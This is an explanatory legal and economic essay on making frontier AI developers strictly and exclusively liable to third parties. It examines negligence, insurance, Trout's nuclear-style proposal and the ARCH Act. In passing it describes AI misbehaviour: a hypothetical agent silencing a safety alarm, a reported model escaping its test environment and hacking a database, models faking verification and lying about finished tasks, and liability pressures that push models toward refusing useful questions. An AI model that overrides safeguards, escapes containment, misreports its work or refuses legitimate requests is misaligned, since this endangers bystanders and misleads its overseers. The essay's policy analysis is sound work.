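# Strict, Exclusive Liability to Third Parties for Frontier AI Developers

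## What strict, exclusive liability to third parties means

Strict, exclusive liability to third parties is a proposed legal rule for cases where an advanced AI model injures someone who had no dealings with it. The company that trained the model pays whether or not it was careless (strict liability), and the injured person cannot sue anyone else who contributed to the accident (exclusive liability). The rule applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Statutes often identify these companies by how much computation they use in training. The combination of strict and exclusive liability comes from nuclear power law. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) applies it to AI, along with the cap on liability and compulsory insurance that accompany it in the nuclear industry.

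The rule would change tort law, under which people who have been harmed can sue those responsible. In the United States, judges have made most of this law case by case, and it differs from state to state, though a legislature can override it by statute. Tort duties do not depend on a contract. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so someone who has never used a chatbot can already sue an AI developer. The rule would change what that person has to prove and whom they can sue.

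Suppose a software firm builds an agent (a program that plans and carries out tasks by itself) on top of a frontier model and sells it to cold-storage warehouses to run their refrigeration. At one warehouse, the shift manager tells the agent to cut the electricity bill, and it does so partly by silencing a pressure alarm that kept triggering shutdowns. A pipe bursts, and ammonia drifts across the road to a bus stop, where it damages the lungs of a woman waiting there.

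### Strict

In an ordinary negligence suit, the woman would have to prove four things against each company she sued. The first is duty, meaning that the defendant owed her care. This is seldom a problem in cases of bodily injury, but it is a real obstacle for people who lose only money or suffer only distress. The second is breach, meaning that the defendant did less than a reasonable company would have done. Courts look here at expert opinion, safety statutes and industry practice. The third is causation, a link between that lapse and her injury. The fourth is damage, which in her case means medical bills, lost wages and scarred lungs.

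Under strict liability, the woman no longer has to prove breach, so it doesn't matter how well the developer tested the model or whether any test known at the time would have caught the fault. She must still show that she belongs to the group the rule protects, that the model caused her injury, and what she lost. Causation is a little easier to prove, because she only has to connect her injury to what the model did, rather than to a particular precaution the developer failed to take.

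American law already treats a few activities this way. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives two standard examples, using dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. People who do either must pay for the injuries that result, even if they took reasonable precautions.

Strict liability differs from absolute liability, a term lawyers use loosely but which usually means liability with few or no defenses. Trout's version of strict liability removes most defenses based on the developer's fault or the claimant's conduct. The two that remain are that the claimant wrongfully caused the accident herself and that she failed to limit her own losses. The woman would lose if she had sabotaged the pipe, and she would collect less if she had refused a treatment that would have saved part of her lung function. The developer could also contest the facts. For example, if the pipe was so corroded that it would have burst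 even with the alarm on, the agent did not cause the leak and the developer owes nothing.

### Third party

A third party here is a person harmed by the model who is not its developer, customer or user. The woman at the bus stop is a third party. The warehouse company is a customer because it bought the agent, and if ammonia ruins its stock, it can seek compensation under its contract with the seller. The shift manager is a user because he gave the agent its instructions, so he is not a third party even if the same cloud injures him. A statute would have to settle whether his colleagues on the loading dock are third parties.

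*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) draws the same line between "product" and "non-product" accidents. In a product accident, the victim is a customer, as when one firm's coding agent plants a bug in another firm's core platform and brings it down. In a non-product accident, the victim is an outsider. Trout's example is a model that, while still in testing, copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The distinction matters because customers, unlike outsiders, can push a supplier with a bad safety record toward care by refusing to buy from it or paying it less, even where liability is weak.

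His example of a non-product accident is no longer far-fetched. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* cites a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test environment and carried out a hacking operation against another company's online database, although nobody had sold or deployed anything to that company.

### Exclusive, and the supply chain

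A good many companies stand between the chip factory and the bus stop.

| Party | What it does | In the ammonia leak |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and cloud suppliers | Make the processors and rent out the computing on which models train and run | Supplied the developer |
| Frontier developer | Trains the model and sells access to it | Trained the model inside the agent |
| Integrator | Builds a product or agent on someone else's model | Wrote and sold the refrigeration agent |
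| Deployer | Puts the model to work in its own business | Ran the warehouse |
| User | Gives the instructions | The shift manager |
| Bystander | Has no dealings with the model | The woman at the bus stop |

At the top of the chain, a handful of companies dominate chip production and a few cloud companies rent out most of the computing. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, expect many intermediary firms to build their agents on models from a small number of developers, so one faulty model can fail in many applications at once. In practice, one company can also fill several of the roles in the table. Google makes chips, rents out computing and trains models, and a developer that uses its model for its own research is also the deployer and user.

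How much a developer can see and control the use of its model depends on how it releases the model. Most frontier developers keep the model on their own servers and sell access, so they can monitor what customers do and cut them off. A developer that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can do neither, because anyone can copy the model, alter it and remove its safeguards.

Exclusive liability means that, of everyone in the table, only the developer can be liable for the woman's injury. She cannot sue the integrator or the warehouse, however careless they were. This is unusual compared with the ordinary ways of dividing a loss among several wrongdoers. Suppose her losses come to $10 million, and a jury assigns 20 percent of the fault to the developer, 50 percent to the integrator and 30 percent to the warehouse.

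- Under joint and several liability, she may collect the whole $10 million from any one of them. If she picks the developer, it can then pursue the integrator for $5 million and the warehouse for $3 million. Should the integrator turn out to be bankrupt, the other defendants absorb its share and she still gets paid in full.
- Under several liability, each defendant owes her only its own share. If the integrator is bankrupt she goes without $5 million.
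- Under exclusive liability, the developer owes her $10 million and the others owe her nothing. There is no need for the jury to divide up the fault.

Strict liability helps the victim by sparing her the hardest part of her case, proving negligence, but exclusive liability lets her sue only the developer. If the developer is judgment-proof (unable to pay what it owes, and therefore less motivated to prevent the harm), she can't recover the shortfall from anyone else. This is why the proposal includes compulsory insurance.

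Liability can be strict without being exclusive. A blasting contractor is strictly liable to the neighbors, but they can also sue a site owner who carelessly hired an incompetent contractor.

Lawyers use the term *channeling* for directing claims or costs to one party. Legal channeling, as in the example, bars suits against anyone else. Economic channeling lets the victim sue other parties too, but one party's insurance covers them all. Under either kind, a statute can preserve or abolish the developer's right of recourse, which is its right to recover from the integrator some of what it paid the woman.

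Strict, exclusive liability is usually also "limited", meaning that the statute caps the total the developer can owe for one accident. This is unrelated to the "limited" in "limited company". The cap would never affect a claim by a single victim at a bus stop, but the claims of ten thousand victims might exceed it. Those victims would then either share the capped amount, or some other source, most likely the government, would make up the difference.

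### How the victim would sue in the United States today

No such statute currently protects the woman or limits whom she can sue. She could sue the developer, the integrator and the warehouse together, and could draw on three bodies of doctrine.

Negligence is the safest ground for a claim because, on Ramakrishnan's reading of current law, it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a scenario close to her case, in which a user gives a model an innocuous goal, such as making money, and the model pursues it by hacking into bank accounts. They think it plausible that existing law would make the developer liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against a dangerous malfunction, but they stress how little case law there is on general-purpose models.

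The woman's harder problem is that an integrator stands between her and the developer. The developer will say that its model was sound and that the integrator connected it to an alarm system without proper checks. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly retrains a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. He doubts that any court would hold the original developer liable unless the developer had some reason to expect the university to be careless. The proposed rule would instead make the developer liable for a covered accident, even if the integrator's mistake caused it.

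Products liability would help her more, if it applies. It makes commercial sellers liable for injuries from defective products, in some respects without proof of carelessness, though many of its tests closely resemble negligence. But according to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service governed by ordinary negligence. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal trial court in Florida refused in 2025 to dismiss a suit over a chatbot, and the parties agreed to settle before any appeal court could rule on the question. Even if software is a product, the doctrine depends on a commercial sale or distribution, so it would not cover a model that escaped from a laboratory or was stolen. Courts have also been reluctant to hold the maker of a sound component strictly liable when another manufacturer builds it into a defective product, an argument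 the developer in the ammonia case would surely make.

The doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, which covers dynamite and tigers, imposes strict liability for uncommon activities that create a high risk of harm even when people carry them out with care. Courts weigh the size of the risk, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much good it does. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that AI fits the doctrine because its creators admit that they do not know what it can do, and Weil takes a similar view of frontier development. But van der Merwe and colleagues observe that courts seldom add to the list of such activities, and typically decline to apply the doctrine to the maker of a dangerous object once the maker no longer controls the object. That second limit could protect the developer in the example, which sold access to its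 model through an integrator to a warehouse it had perhaps never heard of.

Some scholars would add another route by treating the agent like an employee. The doctrine of *respondeat superior* makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit on the job, and Weil and colleagues think it could plausibly extend to agents that act for their designers or users. The woman would still have to argue over whose employee the agent was.

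### From reactors to frontier models

The nuclear version dates from 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to govern liability and insurance for civilian reactors, which private insurers had been unwilling to cover. A 1966 amendment added strict liability by providing for operators to give up their fault-based defenses after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The American scheme channels liability economically, so the operator's cover pays even if the victim sues the company that built the reactor. The international nuclear conventions of the 1960s went further and barred most such suits.

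Trout's short 2024 workshop paper applies this to AI. His proposal covers Critical AI Occurrences, events in which AI caused, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. He leaves the exact test open but suggests it could include a monetary threshold, particular technical failures, particular threats (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear), or damage to critical infrastructure. For such events, the frontier developer alone would be liable, without proof of fault and up to a cap.

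Trout argues that liability should be strict because the developer is the least-cost avoider, the party able to prevent the harm most cheaply, and because it imposes a far greater risk on the victim than the victim imposes on it. He argues that liability should be exclusive because a single defendant means less litigation and because insurers can then commit all their capacity to one policyholder. Otherwise, the same accident might lead to claims on the policies of a dozen firms. The cap keeps premiums affordable. Trout wants to set it well above what the developer could pay from its own assets, which is already the practical limit on liability. He doubts that a cap far above about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would only make them do less. That would be a loss because frontier AI may bring externalized benefits, which are gains to people who do not pay for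 them. Ramakrishnan gives those same benefits as a reason to keep the fault requirement.

The 2024 scheme relies heavily on compulsory insurance. Trout worries that the boldest developers will be those that most underestimate the danger. Because they must pay premiums, they face the cost of that danger before an accident instead of after it. He also expects insurers to act somewhat like regulators, though he does not claim that they could replace regulation. Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants, and he thinks AI insurers would likewise model the risks, monitor developers and lobby for stricter safety rules.

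The 2025 article restates the liability rule in one sentence as "strict, limited, and exclusive for a narrow set of non-product catastrophic accidents". Catastrophic here means rare, sudden and costing more than $100 million. The article is mainly about insurance and mostly assumes that existing liability law stays in place. Trout, by then at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (which did not fund the work), recommends requiring only the few developers at the very frontier to carry insurance, for about $2 billion or more, with no exclusions for infrastructure failure or weapons of mass destruction. The article treats exclusive liability as a useful addition that could concentrate insurers' capacity and lower premiums.

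The 2024 paper put the judgment-proof problem first among its reasons for compulsory insurance. The later paper finds little sign of that problem at the major developers and relies more on competitive pressure, underinvestment in safety research and overconfident founders.

The narrowing also changes who can use the rule. Under the 2024 wording, the ammonia leak might qualify even if it hurt only one person, provided a shift in the wind would have carried the cloud over a full stadium. Under the 2025 wording, a woman who was the only person injured almost certainly could not use the rule. She would have to sue under ordinary tort law, where she would need to prove breach but could sue any company in the supply chain. Her lawyer would therefore need to know how large the accident was, or might have been, before deciding which companies to sue.

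## Deciding whether to require proof of fault

The woman at the bus stop cares about proof of fault because proving it is expensive and she may not succeed. A legislature also has reason to care because developers consider what an accident would cost them when they choose their precautions and decide whether to release a model at all. Both sides of the argument over fault start from the same economic model of those choices.

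### Care and activity

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, judged the two rules by the benefits people get from their activities, minus both what they spend on preventing accidents and the losses from accidents that still happen. He left out the cost of running the courts, people's dislike of risk, and fairness between injurer and victim.

In the simplest version of his model, only the injurer can affect the risk, by choosing how much care to take and how much of the activity to carry on. If it spends x on care, an accident happens with probability p(x) and does harm h, so the expected harm is p(x)h. Extra care is worth buying until the next dollar cuts expected harm by less than a dollar. The amount spent at that point is c, and the expected harm that remains is r.

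Under strict liability, the injurer pays for both its spending on care, x, and the expected harm, p(x)h. Society wants to minimize the same sum, so the injurer spends c, the amount of care that minimizes it. Negligence leads to the same spending if courts set the standard of due care at c. An injurer that spends less than c is liable for all the harm it causes, while one that spends c owes no damages, so c is the cheapest choice.

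The two rules lead to different amounts of the activity. Suppose the activity earns the injurer b. It goes ahead under strict liability only if b is larger than c + r, but under negligence it goes ahead if b is larger than c, because a careful injurer never pays r. When b lies between c and c + r, the activity goes ahead under negligence even though it costs more than it is worth. In Shavell's taxi example, careful drivers owe nothing under negligence to the pedestrians they hit, so fares cover the car and the driver's time but not the injuries. Rides are then too cheap, people take too many of them, and more pedestrians are injured.

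A frontier developer's level of activity includes whether it releases a model, how many copies run, and how much those copies may do without supervision. Suppose a release would earn the developer $25 million before safety costs and, with no precautions, cause $40 million in expected harm to outsiders. Testing and safeguards costing $10 million would cut the expected harm to $20 million, and any further precaution would cost more than the harm it prevented.

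| Developer's choice | Its profit under negligence | Its profit under strict liability | Net value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without care | −$15m | −$15m | −$15m |
| Release with care | +$15m | −$5m | −$5m |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under negligence, the developer spends $10 million on care, earns $25 million from releasing the model and keeps $15 million, while outsiders bear an expected $20 million of harm. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for that harm too and would expect to lose $5 million, so it holds the model back. On these numbers that is the right decision, because the release would cost $30 million in care and expected harm to produce $25 million.

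This argument is strongest when the victims are strangers, which is one reason to limit strict liability to third parties. When the victims are customers, Shavell found that negligence also produces the right amount of activity, as long as the customers know the risk. Diners who know how often a careful restaurant still poisons people will consider that risk when deciding whether to eat there. But a warehouse operator who underestimates how often an AI refrigeration agent goes wrong will use it too much.

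Strict liability has a drawback when victims can also affect the risk. No rule based on the care people took and the harm done can lead both injurers and victims to moderate their activity, because that would require each to bear the whole loss. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, nonetheless thinks the injurer's behavior usually matters more, because injurers have more precautions to choose among and victims already have good reason to avoid death or maiming, whoever pays.

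Shavell makes an exception for damage to property, which matters for AI because a company whose files were encrypted by an escaped model could have kept backups. He assumes throughout that careless victims lose some or all of their claim, whereas Trout's scheme drops most defenses of that kind. Under a statute that followed Trout, the company would recover in full even if it had kept no backups. A drafter worried about this could restore the defense of victim carelessness for property losses alone.

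### What a court can check

In the 1980 model, courts know what due care is and can tell whether the injurer took it. Shavell relaxes that assumption in the 2018 article. A court may misjudge what a precaution costs or achieves, misjudge what the firm did, or never learn that the precaution existed. Under negligence, firms then have no reason to take the precautions a court will miss, and they may overdo the ones it will notice. In his example, a construction firm subject to negligence might keep an old crane because a victim would struggle to prove that the firm needed a newer one. Under strict liability, the firm would buy the new crane whenever that cost less than the accidents it prevented. The court would need to know only how much harm the crane had done (Shavell sets questions of causation aside).

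Many of a frontier laboratory's precautions are hard for outsiders to judge, such as how closely staff read test logs, how long outside testers had with the model, and how well engineers sealed off the test environment. Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence, provides some of the best evidence of this, pointing out that former employees of the laboratories founded many of the independent organizations that test frontier models, and that many of these experts probably still own shares in their old firms. The organizations also depend on the laboratories' goodwill for access to models, and academics have their own reasons to stay on good terms with the industry. A plaintiff may therefore have the developer's documents and still find nobody both able and willing to explain them to a jury.

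A developer also can't easily look up what due care requires. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat a breach of industry standards as strong evidence of negligence, but a handful of likely defendants set most of this industry's standards. Precedent will come slowly, because most viable claims settle and the rest can take years or even decades to reach judgment. Those delays would matter less under strict liability, which would face them too but doesn't depend on courts to work out a standard of care.

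Weil's argument for strict liability is mainly about the decision to release a model. In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a 2026 manuscript quoted by Ramakrishnan, he writes that negligence cases focus on marginal precautions. If a model fails because of "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", the plaintiff cannot name a precaution the developer omitted, and the developer is not liable however dangerous the release was. Courts seldom fill this gap, according to Shavell, because they would have to know an activity's value as well as its costs to decide that a firm should have done less of it, and they usually lack that information. The American Law Institute's *Restatement*, a summary of the common law on which judges often rely, describes negligence claims against an "entire activity" as uncommon.

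Ramakrishnan thinks Weil has the law wrong. Releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can count as a lack of care in the business of releasing models, and he finds that description more natural. Courts have also condemned whole activities as negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defense that nobody could have predicted or prevented the model's behavior. Each developer had instead claimed that it took reasonable precautions. He thinks a developer that admitted it could not control the danger would be inviting punitive damages.

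This shows that a court can treat a release as negligent, but not that courts will judge releases accurately. A model with millions of satisfied users and a small chance of causing a disaster is harder to judge than a drug that nobody should take, because a jury would have to weigh the possible disaster against everything else the model does. The prediction is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Ramakrishnan's argument. If juries will make developers pay for dangers that no reasonable precaution could have removed, then negligence makes them liable for much of the remaining harm and will discourage many of the same releases as strict liability.

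How much this choice matters depends on how much risk remains after reasonable care. Shavell would reserve strict liability for activities where a lot remains, because the two rules produce nearly the same result when ordinary care removes nearly all the danger. Frontier models seem to carry that much risk. METR, a nonprofit that tests them, sent developers a questionnaire for a risk report published in May 2026. According to the passage that Ramakrishnan quotes, the companies reported models that got around constraints, faked the verification of their work, and lied to users about having finished a task. The companies' own precautions had not removed these faults. The size of r depends on how often such faults would lead to a catastrophe, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

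Other writers reach strict liability by different routes. Ramakrishnan lists Lior and Scherer among the scholars who would replace negligence. Lior's 2020 article connects strict liability with AI monopolies. In 2016, Scherer proposed making strict liability the normal rule for any AI that a specialist agency had not certified as safe. Under this proposal, the agency would make the difficult judgment about care before an accident, instead of a jury making it afterward. That would work only if the agency had the expertise that courts lack.

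### Benefits that the developer does not collect

The worked example left out the release's benefits to people who don't pay for it. Suppose these externalized benefits come to $15 million. With care, the release is now worth $10 million to society ($25 million plus $15 million, less $10 million of care and $20 million of harm). The developer still loses $5 million under strict liability and makes $15 million under negligence, so this time strict liability stops a release that should go ahead and negligence allows it.

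Any outside benefit above $5 million would reverse the conclusion in this example. More generally, a developer under strict liability ignores the outside benefits, while a careful developer under negligence ignores both the outside benefits and the remaining harm, which partly cancel out. The careful developer's profit is closer to the social value of the release under negligence than under strict liability whenever the outside benefits exceed half the remaining harm, or $10 million here. Nobody can put a figure on either quantity for a real frontier model, and much of the disagreement about requiring proof of fault comes from different guesses about them.

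Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability makes businesses pay all the costs of their activities even when they do not collect all the benefits, and a general-purpose technology is especially likely to have benefits that its developer does not collect. An old reply, which an English judge made about a dangerous machine in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), is that a business unable to pay for the damage it causes ought to close. Ramakrishnan answers that markets don't separate good products from bad that reliably. Liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market or reduced their production, even though vaccines do far more good than harm.

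He is also concerned with smaller decisions than whether to release a model, such as how the model should respond when a user asks how much of a common medicine is safe to take. Most people who ask this are trying to avoid an overdose, but a few may be planning one. Under strict liability, the developer pays whenever the answer contributes to self-harm and earns nothing when it prevents an accident, so it has good reason to train the model to refuse. Under negligence, it pays only if giving the answer was unjustified. The same pressure could lead a developer to favor corporate customers over the public, because some members of the public will be mentally ill and the developer will sometimes have to pay for harm they suffer.

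A beginner might learn to program from a model, then use that skill to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and empty it. A criminal might use a model that sends e-mail efficiently to spread malware to many more computers. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would make the developers pay merely because they released useful tools. Courts have been wary of such claims even under negligence, ruling for instance that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers hold driving licenses. He adds that a developer cannot foresee all the ways people might misuse a general-purpose model, which makes the risk difficult to insure.

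These examples count more against a general rule of strict liability than against the narrow one Trout proposes. Someone who takes the overdose is a user, so a rule for third parties would not cover him. The owner of the wallet is a third party, and a patient whose doctor relied on a chatbot's plausible but mistaken diagnosis might be one too, but their losses would be far too small to count as catastrophes. A statute could also exclude deliberate misuse from the covered harms.

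A problem remains in fields where a catastrophe is possible, such as computer security and biology. The same answer can help a defender or an attacker, and a developer that pays for every attack but gets no credit for the defense will train its model to refuse both. Some of this caution already exists under today's negligence-based law. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent queries on some topics to a less capable model. Strict liability would presumably add to the caution, but nobody has measured by how much.

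Ramakrishnan expects this problem to grow as dangerous abilities spread. Once many models can attack computer networks, one more adds little to the attackers' power, and publishing its weights may help defenders more than attackers. But Shavell argues that it makes no difference how many others carry on the same activity, because if strict liability makes one blasting firm safer, it does so whether the town has one such firm or fifty. His proof assumes that each firm endangers a separate group of people, which is roughly true of blasting but not of hacking tools, since a criminal whom one developer turns away can use another's model against the same victims. The assumption holds better when a model causes the harm unprompted. If this model had not silenced the alarm at the warehouse, a rival's model would not have done so in its place.

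Supporters of strict liability answer the whole objection by proposing to subsidize the benefits. Shavell recommends combining strict liability with subsidies, and in a 2024 essay Weil proposed grants, tax credits and prizes for beneficial kinds of AI. In the worked example, a $15 million grant for releasing the model turns the developer's $5 million loss into a $10 million gain, which equals the release's value to society.

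Ramakrishnan doubts that any agency could work out the right amount to pay developers of a technology with so many uses. His stronger objection is that a general payment would not stop models from refusing useful requests. Suppose that answering a certain kind of security question earns a developer $1 million, exposes it to $3 million of expected liability, and saves other people $6 million. If the model answers, society gains $4 million overall but the developer loses $2 million, so the developer has the model refuse. Paying the developer $15 million for its work in general would not change that decision, because it would get the money either way and still save $2 million by refusing. Only a payment for answering this kind of question would help, and a government would need a separate one for every kind of useful answer that developers were withholding.

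He is right about the logic. A general subsidy can correct the decision to release a model, but not the model's behavior after release. A narrow rule reduces the problem without a subsidy, because it removes the $3 million of liability for every question that could not lead to a covered catastrophe. For the questions that could, a legislature would have to accept some excess refusals or pay for particular uses, perhaps by subsidizing access for hospitals and security researchers.

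### Treating a malfunction as evidence of carelessness

Ramakrishnan agrees that proving fault can be too hard, but he would keep the fault requirement and change how a plaintiff satisfies it. Under his "behavioral malfunction doctrine", a plaintiff who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way would not need any other evidence that the developer was careless.

American courts already reason like this in some cases. Under *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a jury may infer negligence from an accident of a kind that ordinarily happens only when someone has been negligent. Many states apply a similar doctrine to products that plainly malfunction. The milder form of Ramakrishnan's version would affect only the burden of production, the minimum evidence a plaintiff needs before a judge will let the jury decide. Evidence of the malfunction would meet that burden, and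 the jury could then find for either side. The stronger form would also shift the burden of persuasion, so the developer would lose unless it convinced the jury that it had taken reasonable care.

Everything then depends on what counts as a malfunction. He suggests several definitions that courts could use separately or together:

- The model did something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person had done it.
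- It violated a clear expectation of safety held by users or by the public.
- It went against the developer's own specific intentions, or against intentions that a careful developer would have had.

He would also let courts start with a basic idea of malfunction and refine it over time, as they did with the concept of a product defect.

The ammonia leak fits the second definition well, since people expect a refrigeration program to leave the pressure alarms on. The woman could get her case to a jury without a machine learning expert, but she would still have to show whether the developer or the integrator was careless. An older version of *res ipsa loquitur* required that the defendant have exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. Ramakrishnan rejects that version because control is weak evidence of whether a developer was careless. He prefers a newer test, under which the accident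 must be of a type that usually results from negligence by the class of actors to which the defendant belongs. Because the case involves both a developer and an integrator, lawyers could argue at length about which class that was, and strict and exclusive liability would make that argument unnecessary.

The doctrine would also do little to help victims of misuse. A model that writes an effective attack program for a criminal has done what the criminal wanted, and whether it malfunctioned depends on what the developer trained it to refuse.

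The doctrine's economic effect falls somewhere between those of ordinary negligence and strict liability, depending on how often juries wrongly blame careful developers. In the earlier example, the release leaves $20 million of expected harm after the developer spends $10 million on care. If juries always recognized careful developers, the developer would earn $15 million, as under ordinary negligence. If they wrongly blamed careful developers half the time, it would expect to pay $10 million in damages and earn $5 million. If they did so more than three times in four, it would not release the model. A legislature that adopted the stronger form of the doctrine could therefore end up with something close to strict liability, plus the cost of a trial about fault.

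Ramakrishnan is close to that position. He is open to a narrow form of strict products liability for egregious malfunctions, because he considers such behavior strong evidence of negligence anyway. He still disagrees with advocates of strict liability about developers that can prove they took every reasonable precaution. He would not hold them liable, partly because a firm that liability would bankrupt under either rule may take more care if doing so lets it avoid liability.

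### What developers find out and what they reveal

The choice between negligence and strict liability also affects how much people learn about the danger. A plaintiff who has to prove negligence will go through the developer's e-mails, test results and internal arguments, and some of what she finds will become public. If she can win without proving fault, she has less reason to investigate. Legal scholars Jacob and Shapira argued in 2022 that this is an advantage of negligence over strict liability. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that damage to a company's reputation deterred it more than the money it lost in court, and other research finding that private lawyers' investigations helped to start car recalls.

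Under strict liability, plaintiffs would probably keep much of their reason to investigate a developer's conduct. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT, alleged that OpenAI had rushed the model to market over the objections of its own safety staff. Punitive damages depend on evidence of such conduct, and in practice so does the amount that juries award for pain and suffering. Ramakrishnan makes this point to defend his malfunction doctrine, under which plaintiffs could also win without such evidence. It supports strict liability equally well if the statute leaves punitive damages available. A statute that abolished them would remove much of the reason to investigate.

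The effect on the developer's own research is more serious, because most of what anyone knows about the risks of frontier models comes from the companies that build them. A company that studies a danger creates documents that a plaintiff can later use against it, so makers of toxic substances have often found it safer not to study the dangers of their products. Regulators in other dangerous industries partly offset this incentive by requiring tests and disclosures, but Ramakrishnan finds no comparable regime for AI in the United States.

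Whether negligence or strict liability gives a company more reason to avoid safety research depends on what the research would show. If a study shows staff that a model sometimes disables safety equipment, a plaintiff suing for negligence can use it to prove that the company knew of the danger and released the model anyway. Under strict liability, that knowledge matters only to punitive damages and to the jury's sympathies. However, a record of thorough testing is a defense under negligence, and it helps the company much less under strict liability.

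Strict liability makes logs and studies that could prove causation more dangerous for a developer to keep, because a victim who proves that the model caused her injury has nearly won. Ramakrishnan applies this to a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, its records may show that an attacker used it. If it publishes the weights, the victims may never find out which model the attacker used. Both strict liability and negligence therefore give the developer a reason to publish, which is the riskier choice. But a jury could hold that choice against the developer under negligence, while its reason for publishing would not matter under strict liability.

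Ramakrishnan concludes that strict liability makes disclosure worse in one respect and better in another, and that neither rule will get developers to investigate as they should. That seems right, so a legislature should not choose between the rules based on their effect on disclosure, which it can address directly. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages against a developer that loses a tort case if it failed to take reasonable steps to discover and report the incident, or did not employ competent independent investigators. For catastrophes, he would consider making directors and officers personally liable if the company had hired no such investigators.

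He doubts that even these penalties could outweigh the reasons liability gives developers not to look for risks, a problem he considers most serious where the harm could bankrupt them. He would have the law require developers to investigate their models' risks beforehand and empower independent parties to check the work. Under negligence, the resulting records would also help a court judge whether the developer took care, and under strict liability they could help the woman at the bus stop connect her injury to the model.

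## Defining the covered harms and what victims must prove

A legislature that wants to drop the fault requirement only for catastrophes has to define a catastrophe. It could do so by the size of the losses, by whether the model involved has dangerous abilities, or by a list of certain kinds of accident. The choice determines who can use the rule and how much they still have to prove.

### Counting the losses

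The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill in July 2026 for state legislatures to adopt. Its author, Tsalidis, in *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (the ARCH Act), would make frontier developers strictly liable for "catastrophic harm". That means harm from an AI model that results in at least one of the following:

- the deaths of 100 or more people
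- substantial physical injury or illness to 500 or more people
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of another asset whose disruption would have a debilitating effect on the state's security, economy, public health or safety

The deaths or injuries can come from one event, or from everything that a single developer's models do over twelve months. Counting unrelated incidents together makes the Act cover much more than disasters. If a chatbot caused a hundred unrelated suicides in a year, its developer would be strictly liable for all of them, even if everyone who died was a customer, because the Act protects users as well as third parties. Ramakrishnan's worry about models that refuse useful requests would then extend to everyday conversations about medicine or depression. A drafter could avoid this by requiring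 the losses to come from a single event.

The infrastructure clause sets no numerical threshold for a "significant" disruption. If a model's mistake closed a hospital network's booking system for an afternoon, the developer could not tell whether the disruption was significant until a court ruled. The property clause sets a threshold of a billion dollars, but leaves it unclear whether one developer's models must cause all of that damage.

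Counting losses also gives the victim more to prove. The ARCH Act lets "any person suffering catastrophic harm" sue. No single person suffers a hundred deaths, so courts would presumably let each family sue for its own loss. But a widow suing alone would have to show that the model caused her husband's death and ninety-nine others. She might know nothing about those people, and a court hearing another family's case could reach a different total. A class action would help, but someone would still have to prove every death.

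A law can also use similar thresholds to restrict victims' claims. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, sets its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage, or the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). For harm above that threshold, the bill would protect a developer from liability if it had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly.

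### Singling out dangerous abilities

Weil and Henson would reserve strict liability for AI that is abnormally dangerous. One way to apply that idea is to make a developer strictly liable only for harm that results from a model's abnormally dangerous capabilities. One advantage of this approach is that the developer could find out before releasing a model whether the rule applied, which would be impossible if the rule depended on how many people the model killed.

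Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone can draw the line between abnormally dangerous capabilities and ordinary ones. Extreme cases are easy to classify, such as sending e-mail efficiently or designing a new pathogen without human help. But if the ability to carry out a long, multi-step attack on a power company without help counts as abnormally dangerous, it is unclear whether the ability to find flaws in sophisticated code, or even in simple code, does too. All of these involve much the same skill, and defenders need it as much as attackers do. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that one of its models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser, and a software company has to find such flaws before it can fix them.

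According to Ramakrishnan, these abilities differ importantly only in how much harm each is likely to lead to, and therefore in how good a reason a developer needs for releasing a model that has it. Courts already weigh risks against reasons in negligence cases. A capability rule would require the same weighing but give courts less freedom to consider the benefits.

This objection is strong against letting courts decide case by case which abilities are abnormally dangerous, but weaker against a list written by a legislature or an agency. Statutes often draw somewhat arbitrary lines. Both the ARCH Act and California's frontier AI law, for example, use a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to identify frontier developers. An agency could likewise list specific tasks and test whether a model can perform them. It would sometimes cover too much and sometimes too little, but developers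 would at least know whether they were covered.

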